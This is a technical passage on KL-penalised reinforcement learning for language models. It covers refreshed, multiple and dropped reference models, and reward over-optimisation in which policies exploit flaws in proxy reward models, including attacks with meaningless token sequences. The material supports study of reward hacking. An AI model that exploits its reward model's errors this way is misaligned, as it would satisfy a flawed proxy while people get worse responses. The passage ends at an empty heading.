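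Repeated resets do not produce a marginal prior either. A marginal prior averages the policies for situations that the default does not distinguish, whereas a reset copies a single policy for each prompt. In the vaccine example with 30 percent beginners and λ = 0.5, the optimal default gives the plain answer 23.7 percent of the time. The plain answer has an average reward of 0.3 and the technical answer 0.7. If the model has no information about who is asking and the developer resets the reference after each round, each round multiplies the odds of the technical answer by exp(0.8), or 2.23. Starting from even, the odds reach about 3,000 to 1 after ten rounds.

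### Refreshed and averaged references

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tested moving references in DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. Their hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ training steps. Their soft update sets the reference's parameters after every step to a weighted average, with weight α on the policy and 1 − α on the old reference.

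The penalty still weakens under averaging, but more slowly. Suppose that averaging the parameters also averaged the log-probabilities, and that the policy reached its optimum before each update. Each update would then add α · r/λ to the reference's log-probabilities, up to a constant. After t updates, the reference would equal the original reference tilted once at λ/(αt). With α = 0.6, five soft updates would have the same effect as three resets.

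Gorbatovski and colleagues expected updating the reference to help for a different reason. The gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to σ(s), where s is the implicit reward of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one. At the start, s is 0 and σ(s) is 0.5. When s reaches −4, σ(s) is 0.018, and the factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) in the loss's curvature is about a fourteenth of its initial value. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses and shifts probability to text outside the dataset. They suspect that this is hard to reverse once the curvature is so small. Copying the policy into the reference returns s to 0.

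They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against another model's. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent, with α = 0.8 for soft updates and τ = 32 for hard ones.

| Method | Base model: frozen | Soft | Hard | Instruction-tuned model: frozen | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
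| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The results on narrower tasks were less consistent. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and α = 0.6, DPO with soft updates won 35.0 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO on assistant dialogues and lost 40.6 percent.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that lowering λ did not work as well as updating the reference. At the same divergence from the original model, GPT-4 rated the models trained with updates higher. This could not happen if every round reached its optimum, because a fixed reference with a smaller λ would produce the same policy. But copying the policy into the reference every 32 or 512 steps ends each round long before its optimum. DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses, so the probabilities of all other responses depend heavily on the path that training takes.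 The benchmark gains are therefore evidence that moving the reference improves this path, not that the reference has become a better default.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the soft update among its variants of DPO. According to the guide, the trouble with a fixed reference is that the penalty grows until the policy stops improving. In the theory, the penalty is supposed to do this, since the optimal policy stops where further reward no longer justifies further divergence. A developer who moves the reference to get past this point has in effect decided that λ was too high.

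### Resets in long reasoning runs

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, includes resets in a recipe for long reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, with λ = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or levelled off, they copied the policy into the reference and restarted the optimiser, clearing its running averages of past gradients. Over eight consecutive runs, the model improved on its starting point by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in programming and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles.

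The best evidence for resetting the reference model comes from the end of the first run. Extending that run without a reset caused a sharp drop on programming problems, whereas validation scores kept rising after a reset with the same settings. Later runs are weaker evidence because they also used new data, a changed reward, more responses per prompt and a longer context. But the first reset also restarted the optimiser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reference.

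The improvement is unlikely to come from a change of target. As in the experiment by Jia and colleagues, λ is so small that the original target already consists almost entirely of correct answers, so halving λ barely changes the target.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that the KL term can come to dominate the loss. One possible cause at such a small λ is their estimator of the KL term. For a sampled token with probability p under the policy and q under the reference, it adds q/p − log(q/p) − 1. If p is 0.0001 and q is 0.5, this is about 4,990, and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of about 0.5 for that token. They also sampled at a high temperature, which makes rare tokens more common. A reset makes p and q equal, which removes these spikes.

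*ARMOR* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the checkpoint from just before validation accuracy began to fall as the reference. With the base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly. Even with the later checkpoint, the policy collapsed when the penalty weight λ was 0.1 or less, because it could concentrate on a few shortcuts that the reference already used. At λ = 1, the penalty opposed every kind of change.

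### Anchoring to the policy that generated the data

Zhang penalises divergence from the sampler, the policy that produced the training data, rather than from a separate reference model, so the reference moves with the data. The sampler can differ from the policy being trained because one episode can last minutes when models learn to use tools, and workers often generate responses with an outdated checkpoint. The generating software may also compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. The best policy for each update is the sampler tilted by exp(r/λ).

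In this method, λ controls the size of each step and no longer limits the distance from the starting model. The model moves more slowly when the sampler is further behind the trainer. If the sampler is always three updates behind and every update is exact, 12 updates are equivalent to three rounds of resetting.

That equivalence holds for rewards on whole responses. Zhang's main method works on single tokens and replaces the reward with the advantage, which is the expected reward after a token minus the average over the sampler's choices. Advantages average zero under the sampler, which makes the normalising constant Z easier to handle, since at the optimum log Z equals the KL divergence KL(sampler ‖ new policy). Zhang substitutes the policy being trained for the unknown optimum and computes the divergence from the two next-token distributions. The method can therefore learn from one response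 per prompt, but its target differs from the whole-response target because it tilts each token's probability by the expected reward after that token.

### Several references at once

A developer can also penalise divergence from several models together. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve this problem exactly. Let the references be π₁ to πₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the weighted log-ratios combine into a single one:

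Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ) = KL(π ‖ g) − log F,

g(y) = π₁(y)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y)^wₙ / F.

Here F is the sum of the products over all responses, which makes g sum to one. Since F does not depend on the policy, the penalty works as though g, the weighted geometric mean of the references, were the only reference. The optimal policy is g tilted by exp(r/λ). The trainer can use the separate log-ratios without computing g or F.

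The marginal prior is the single default closest on average to many policies. The unknown distribution is therefore the second argument of the KL divergence, which makes the solution an arithmetic mean. With several references, the unknown is instead the one policy that departs from all of them, and it is the first argument.

Suppose one reference gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, another gives each 0.5, and the two have equal weight. The last column shows each mean after tilting at λ = 1 with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A.

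| Mean of the two references | A | B | B after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.482 |
| Geometric | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.215 |

The reference that almost never gives B has much more influence on the geometric mean. If it gave B a probability of zero, the geometric mean would too, whatever probability the other reference gave. Aminian and colleagues replace an earlier approximation, which used a harmonic mean and would give B only 2.9 percent before tilting.

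One reason to use several references is to draw on a wider range of models, but the usual KL penalty rules out any response that even one of them cannot produce. As Aminian and colleagues point out, reversing the KL arguments gives an arithmetic mean of the references, which includes every response that any of them can produce. To get this mean with the usual penalty, a developer could sample each response from a randomly chosen reference, train one model to imitate the samples, and penalise divergence from that model.

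Under the same formula, a developer could also let the reference move and still limit the total divergence by giving weight w to the original reference and 1 − w to the latest policy in each round. If the latest policy is the original tilted by a · r/λ, the next one is the original tilted by ((1 − w)a + 1) · r/λ. The multiplier a settles at 1/w, so the rounds converge to the tilted policy for wλ. In the three-response example with λ = 2 and w = 0.25, they approach the λ = 0.5 policy. The term for the latest policy slows the approach, and the term for the original reference determines the policy the rounds converge to. With w = 0, the total divergence has no limit, as with repeated resets.

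### Dropping the reference

Developers who train on checkable answers have often weakened or removed the KL penalty. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) propose weakening it rather than removing it. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits with written working, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Success depended on a few critical tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit. The model was unusually uncertain at these tokens, and a wrong choice always led to a wrong answer.

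Their method multiplies the penalty at each token by the pretrained model's certainty, raised to a chosen power. Certainty is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 20 characters, an even split between two of them gives a certainty of 0.77. If the chosen power were 10, for example, the penalty at that token would fall to 7 percent of its usual size.

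The weighted penalty led to much better learning than the ordinary one, under which the probability of the right critical token kept falling back to its starting level. The ordinary penalty is already smaller for changes where the reference is uncertain. The weighting strengthens this effect, which helps if the reference is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues concede that the method does not address overconfidence.

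Others argued for removing the penalty altogether, because a model naturally diverges from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite DAPO, a 2025 training algorithm, and several other projects for this argument, but think it applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, and they found that a small penalty kept its outputs more varied and its training more stable.

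Removing the penalty can have little effect on accuracy. When Jia and colleagues removed it from GRPO training of Qwen3-8B, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 59.87 to 60.27 percent, with gains on three and losses on two. With their reward-budgeting method, which divides a fixed total reward among the correct responses to each prompt, removing the penalty lowered the average from 66.53 to 65.65 percent.

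Without a penalty, all policies that always answer correctly score the same on the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the reference assigns three correct responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and wrong ones the remaining 0.50. A policy that always gives the first response earns a reward of 1, and so does the filtered model, which assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The first policy diverges from the reference by 2.303 nats and the filtered model by 0.693, so the filtered model scores higher for any positive λ. At λ = 0 they tie, and the correct policy the model ends up with depends on how it was trained.

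By 2026, leading training recipes for agents had largely dropped the reference. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither the penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues set λ to zero because they found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. Most recipes that train on learned rewards still use the penalty.

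The new recipes instead limit divergence from the sampler, the policy that generates the training data. Lambert attributes this to long episodes and to the mismatch between the sampler and the policy being trained. In TMax, instability grew once episodes exceeded ten turns and was absent below five. DPPO, a new method, estimates how much the two policies differ at each token and leaves the token out of the update if the difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi have rules with the same purpose. These rules restrict how the policy moves from one update to the next, but they assign no value to the starting model's behaviour.

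### Staying close without a penalty

A model may stay near its starting point even when its objective does not reward it for doing so. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO at λ = 0. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO raised performance on the new task and hardly changed the benchmark scores. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only with large losses on the benchmarks.

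To look for the cause, they trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were fully accurate. With both supervised training and reinforcement learning, divergence from the starting model on this task predicted how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothes. A quadratic curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 percent in the language-model experiments. They also built training labels from the fully accurate policy closest to the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the learned distribution mattered more than the algorithm.

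In the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues separated two features of reinforcement learning: training on the model's own responses and learning from mistakes. A method that trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' correct and incorrect responses behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on its own responses, rather than learning from mistakes, therefore kept the model close to its starting point.

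*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion and rules out KL regularisation as the main cause. It found that supervised training could greatly reduce forgetting if the responses were refreshed at every epoch, or pass through the data, but that responses from the initial model alone were not enough.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π0) among the fully correct policies the model can represent. For an unrestricted model, this is the filtered model, which is also the limit of training with the penalty as λ approaches zero. But their forgetting results use the opposite direction, KL(π0 ‖ π), which is infinite for any fully correct policy if the starting model ever makes a mistake. In the digit experiment, the two directions predicted forgetting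 almost equally well.

The proof treats training as alternately selecting the policy's correct responses and fitting the model to them. Ordinary gradient updates can lead to a different policy. Suppose the starting model gives two correct responses probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one 0.6. Training can adjust a separate score for each response, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability, so the more probable one gains faster. If training follows this gradient in tiny steps until 99 percent of responses are correct, the probabilities become 0.950, 0.040 and 0.010, at a divergence of 1.018 nats from the starting model. The closest policy with the same success rate is (0.7425, 0.2475, 0.010), at 0.856 nats. Training stays fairly close to the starting model but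 raises the odds between the two correct responses from 3:1 to 24:1.

A developer can look for the same effect in a real model. If the starting model succeeds with probability p and the trained one with probability q, the smallest possible divergence is

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Any divergence above this minimum comes from changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses or of wrong ones.

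If a training run without a penalty stops early, its length may act as a resource limit of the kind Ortega and colleagues describe. The starting model is still not an optimised default, because nobody chose it to minimise the average divergence across the new tasks.

The length of training also doesn't always correspond to a value of λ. In the example with two correct responses, the tilted policy reaches 99 percent success at λ = 0.2. Someone who inferred λ from the success rate would predict odds of 3 to 1 between the correct responses, but training had made the odds 24 to 1.

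## The penalty as protection against a wrong reward

In bounded decision theory, the utility is correct and the penalty represents the resources the agent uses to pursue it. Developers of language models usually keep the penalty because their reward is a proxy, and a policy that stays near the reference model has less opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors. The same formula can have both interpretations because the penalty also equals the damage an opponent could do by changing the rewards.

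### An opponent who changes the rewards

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, turn the penalised objective into a game. The agent chooses a policy π. An imaginary opponent, who knows π, then subtracts an amount C(y) from the reward of each response y. In a slightly rescaled version of their game, the opponent pays the agent for these changes:

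price = λ · Σ π0(y) · [ exp(C(y)/λ) − 1 ].

The opponent's penalty for lowering a response's reward grows exponentially with the size of the reduction and is proportional to the response's probability under the reference model. The same reduction therefore incurs a larger penalty for a common response than for a rare one. C(y) can also be negative, in which case the opponent raises the reward and its total penalty falls slightly.

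The opponent wants to maximise Σ π(y) · C(y) minus the price. Each response has its own term in this sum, so we can set the derivative for each C(y) to zero separately. This gives π(y) = π0(y) · exp(C(y)/λ), or

C(y) = λ · log [ π(y)/π0(y) ].

At these values the price adds up to zero, because both policies sum to one. The opponent takes Σ π(y) · C(y), which is λ · KL(π ‖ π0). The KL penalty is thus the most that this opponent can take, and the penalised objective is the reward that the agent is sure to keep. (Ortega and Lee's own price lacks the factor λ and the −1, which changes the costs and the value of the game only by constants.)

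In the three-response example at λ = 1, the game ends as follows.

| Reward | Probability under the tilted policy | Opponent's reduction | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | −0.559 | 0.559 |
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.441 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 1.441 | 0.559 |

Every response is now worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Ortega and Lee prove that this always happens at the optimum. If one response were worth more than the rest, the agent could gain by giving it more often. The same equality served earlier as a test of whether a trained model has reached the optimum. An agent that always gave the top-scoring response would lose 2.996 and end up with −0.996. Randomising protects the agent because the opponent can take a lot only from responses that the agent gives much more often than the reference model does.

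λ can now stand for two things, the scarcity of the agent's resources or the developer's distrust of the reward. They call for different adjustments. More computing power is a reason to lower λ under the first meaning, and a more accurate reward model is a reason to lower it under the second.

The equivalence does not show that real reward models make the errors this opponent would choose. Ortega and Lee apply the same transformation to other penalties, including the variance penalty from portfolio theory, and each yields a different opponent, with its own penalty for changing the reward. A KL penalty protects well against reward errors only if the large ones fall on responses that are rare under the reference model. That is plausible when developers train the reward model on the reference model's own responses, since the training data then contains few examples of those rare responses.

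### A guarantee for real errors

The game also yields a guarantee when nobody is acting as an opponent. Let e(y) be the amount by which the proxy overrates response y, so that its true reward is r(y) − e(y). Subtracting the constant λ · log E0[exp(e/λ)] from every error turns the errors into a set of reductions with a price of zero, where E0 is the average over the reference model's responses. The opponent could have chosen these reductions, so they take at most λ · KL(π ‖ π0). Hence

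true mean reward ≥ proxy mean reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π0) − λ · log E0[ exp(e/λ) ].

The last term does not depend on the policy. It stays small if large overestimates are rare enough under the reference model.

Suppose the top-scoring response in the example scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model, and its true reward is 0 instead of 2. At λ = 1 the last term is 0.277, so the guarantee is 0.559 − 0.277 = 0.282. The true mean reward is 0.389, compared with 0.250 for the reference model.

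| λ | KL from reference (nats) | Proxy mean | True mean | True mean if trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.548 | 0.330 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.811 | 0.389 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 1.106 | 1.385 | 0.350 | 0.711 |
| 0.1 | 2.993 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table. The true reward peaks at about 0.40, near λ = 0.76, and then falls to zero. At first, training mostly replaces the worst response with the good middle one, but later it replaces both with the flawed response.

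### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the "gold" reward instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-N.

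The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold reward with

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b describe the initial benefit and the later damage. Under the first formula the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and under the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). The best-of-N formula, chosen from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Bigger proxies gave higher gold rewards. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

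Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but left the gold reward unchanged, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The same divergence also did not indicate the same amount of over-optimisation in PPO and best-of-N, since PPO diverged far more for a similar gain.

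*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Discouraging long answers did not prevent the decline.

Random noise in the reward model would not be enough to make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward then rises by a fixed share of the proxy's gain, equal to the true reward's variance divided by the proxy's variance. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, the true reward rises by half as much as the proxy, however far optimisation goes. For the true reward to fall, the errors must have a different distribution or be related to the quality of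 the responses, as in the three-response example.

More preference data allows a larger divergence, but only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit in a model where the true rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M responses, and a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt. With a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is then at most

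σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first limit is the square-root law. The second is that a policy can select only among suitable responses that appear in the data. With p = 0.001, raising M from 10,000 to a million increases the useful budget from 3.0 to 7.6 nats and the maximum gain from 2.5σ to 3.9σ.

In this model, a comparison gives information only about the responses compared, whereas a real reward model generalises from one response to another. In the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fitted curves that grew with the square root of log M still explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

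### How the shortfall depends on λ

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the policy that is optimal for the proxy with the one that is optimal for the true reward, at the same λ. The two are related by

π_proxy(y) ∝ π_true(y) · exp( e(y)/λ ).

The error thus works like a second reward added to the true one. Overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 7.4 at λ = 0.05 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.01. Their exact formula for the lost true reward contains this exponential factor, and they conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

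This describes the weights better than it describes the loss. The loss cannot exceed the range of the true reward, and in the table it rises from about 0.02 at λ = 2 to 0.36 at λ = 0.5, then levels off at 1 as λ falls further. If the error is independent of the true reward under the reference model, the loss is zero at every λ, because tilting by the error leaves the distribution of true rewards unchanged. The policy then moves further from the reference, but people get equally good responses.

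The same paper proves that the loss is at most proportional to the typical size of the error under the reference model. The constant of proportionality is, in the worst case, exp(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest reward in absolute value. In the example at λ = 1, the bound is 10.6, while the actual loss is 0.087. The bound shows that a small enough error does little harm, but it is too loose to use for choosing λ.

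Averaging several reward models can reduce the error in the reward before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the resulting policy approaches the one for the true reward at a rate of 1/√n for n models. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share, and shared errors are likely if developers fine-tuned all the models from the same base model. A developer can also estimate before training where the true reward will peak, by weighting sampled responses by their proxy scores, as when estimating the frontier, but then averaging the responses' trusted scores. This estimate fails if the responses that the proxy overrates are too rare to appear in the sample.

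### A small divergence can hide a large change

Suppose the reference model gives some response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so that it would never appear in practice. A new policy gives it 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. The divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01/e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.99 · log 0.99 = 0.954 − 0.010 = 0.944 nats.

Training has multiplied the response's probability by more than 10⁴¹, yet the policy has diverged less from the reference model than the tilted policy for λ = 0.5 does in the three-response example. A huge increase in a response's probability adds little to the divergence if the response is still uncommon. If the policy produced this response one time in a thousand, the divergence would be 0.092 nats.

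Whether this matters depends on how much reward such responses can earn. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that score highly under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the reference model, Llama 2-chat. Its log-probability under the reference model was about −1,340, so a policy that gave this response 1 percent of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by only 0.02. Other ways of using the same divergence would raise it far more.

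### Heavy-tailed rewards

The situation is different if extreme rewards are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's responses have heavy-tailed rewards, then for any target mean reward and any positive limit on divergence from the reference model, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

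One such policy gives the responses scoring above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t and scales down the probabilities of the rest. The mean reward rises by at least about c. If F(t) is the probability of exceeding t under the reference model, the divergence is roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t)/F(t)]. For a heavy tail, −log F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

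If c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, one response in 100,000 scores above the threshold. If F(t) = 1/t³, the mean reward rises by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the mean reward rises by 10 with a KL divergence of 10 nats.

Z = E0[exp(r/λ)] is then infinite for every λ, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the tilted policy does not exist. If heavy-tailed errors are the cause, the guarantee for the true reward is also lost, because its last term is infinite. The policy in the example gives its usual responses 99,999 times in 100,000, so its true reward barely changes if that reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a sharp rise in the proxy reward without improvement in the true reward "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

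They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as λ falls. The result requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, as Gaussian tails do, because otherwise Z becomes infinite once λ is small enough.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and one of their examples shows what can happen without it. True quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of average quality and scores all others exactly. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come mostly from mediocre responses with large positive noise, so strong selection for the score cannot raise expected quality more than one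 standard deviation above average.

Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of heavy tails in practice. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, although its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and can only resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over some range. The gold reward still declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related. Their theorem shows only that harmful policies exist. Reinforcement learning has to find them by sampling, and it will not sample a response with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ unless earlier updates have made it more likely.

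A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded with clipped profits would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passed the clipping limit.

### Penalising large probability ratios

Another remedy is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1,

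D_α(π ‖ π0) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y)^α · π0(y)^(1−α),

which puts more weight on large ratios. For the policy that gives a response of probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ 1 percent of the time, the divergence of order 2 is 90.8 nats, compared with 0.944 for KL.

The theorem assumes that the probability of a reward differing from the reference model's mean reward by more than x is at most 2 · exp(−(x/k)^θ) for some constants k and θ. A θ of 2 corresponds to Gaussian tails, and values below 1 allow heavy tails, though not power laws such as 1/x³. Under this assumption, the gain in mean reward is at most of the order of (D_α + constant)^(1/θ), so the gain is finite for any fixed D_α.

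For order 2 there is a simpler bound that also covers many power laws. The reward gain is the covariance, under the reference model, between the reward and the ratio π/π0. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so

reward gain ≤ σ · √( exp(D₂) − 1 ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. The bound needs only a finite σ, and it falls to zero with the divergence. Both bounds limit how far the proxy can rise. Neither implies that the true reward rises with it.

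The best policy under a Rényi constraint of order α weights each response by (r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)) and drops every response that scores below the threshold t. At order 2, the weight is proportional to how far the score exceeds t, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the score. The Rényi constraint therefore limits the influence of extreme scores, but it may remove low-scoring responses, which a KL penalty never does.

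Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and made the proxy rewards heavy-tailed by raising their size to the power of 6, 8 or 10. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the score usually rose and levelled off. In a second experiment, they trained a model to attack the reward model with meaningless token sequences, and the results were similar.

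These results favour the Rényi penalty, but the experiments used a coefficient of 1 for every order. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. Some of the added stability may come from this stronger penalty, and a larger KL coefficient might have provided it too.

Best-of-N needs no penalty to limit how much more likely a response becomes than under the reference model, because its probability can grow by at most a factor of N. With N = 10,000, a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference model would still practically never appear, although the KL divergence from that model may exceed 8 nats.

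### What a uniform reference leaves out

In the opponent's game, the reference model determines the penalty attached to each response, so the probabilities it assigns matter as much as λ. A uniform reference attaches the same penalty to every response, sensible or gibberish. In the three-response example at λ = 1, with the top-scoring response flawed, a uniform reference leads to a policy that gives the flawed response 67 percent of the time and has a true mean of 0.245. The original reference, which makes the flawed response rare, leads to a true mean of 0.389.

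Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the comparison on language models. They trained Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform reference. They also divided the bonus by response length. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the summaries against human-written ones.

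At the learning rate that suited KL-penalised training, the smaller model over-optimised with every entropy coefficient tested. At a tenth of that rate, it won about half of its comparisons, up from 30 to 35 percent before reinforcement learning and similar to a well-tuned KL run, but it did equally well with no entropy bonus. The larger model never improved on its starting point, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty.

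The models that over-optimised also became more random. An entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over many strings of tokens, most of which are nonsense. The KL penalty discourages randomness that the reference model lacks. But a run with too small a KL coefficient also over-optimised.

SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, works well even though it has the same theoretical basis as the entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed dataset and built-in margin between preferred and rejected responses partly substitute for the reference model. Training on newly generated responses lacks those limits.

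### A reference that neglects an option

An informative reference can also do harm by penalizing a good response too heavily. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for users who want different things. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and prefers x to y with probability σ(γ · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and γ measures how strongly utility affects choices. RLHF fits one reward to everyone's comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility possible within the KL budget to the average utility the method achieves.

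Their main example has three options. With γ = 10 and a minority of 3 users in 10,000, the utilities are as follows.

| Option | Utility to the majority | Utility to the minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons pair a or b with c. Option a wins 0.027 percent of its comparisons with c. Option b wins 0.035 percent, because the minority almost always chooses b over c. The reward model therefore ranks b above a, although a is over 300 times as useful on average.

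Without a KL constraint this mistake would not matter, because the policy would always choose c. But suppose the reference assigns almost half the probability to each of a and b, and a tiny probability to c. A KL budget of log 2, or 0.693 nats, is enough to choose freely between a and b but not to make c common. RLHF shifts the policy to b, and average utility falls from 0.050 under the reference to 0.0003.

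Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with γ with a KL constraint, but no faster than γ² without one. Their example of exponential growth is a worst case, and it relies on comparisons from a very different distribution than the reference model's. The researchers do not know whether the distortion can be as large when the two distributions match, as they roughly do when developers collect comparisons of the reference model's own responses.

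An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not fit a reward but looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy in the budget. In the example it would choose a, which users choose over b in 73 percent of comparisons. Its distortion is at most about γ/2 for large γ, so at γ = 10 it achieves at least a fifth of the best average utility within the budget. No method can guarantee more in general if each user gives only one comparison. Nash learning cannot bring c within the budget, because the reference model and the budget still determine which policies are possible.

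### When a fixed reference protects better

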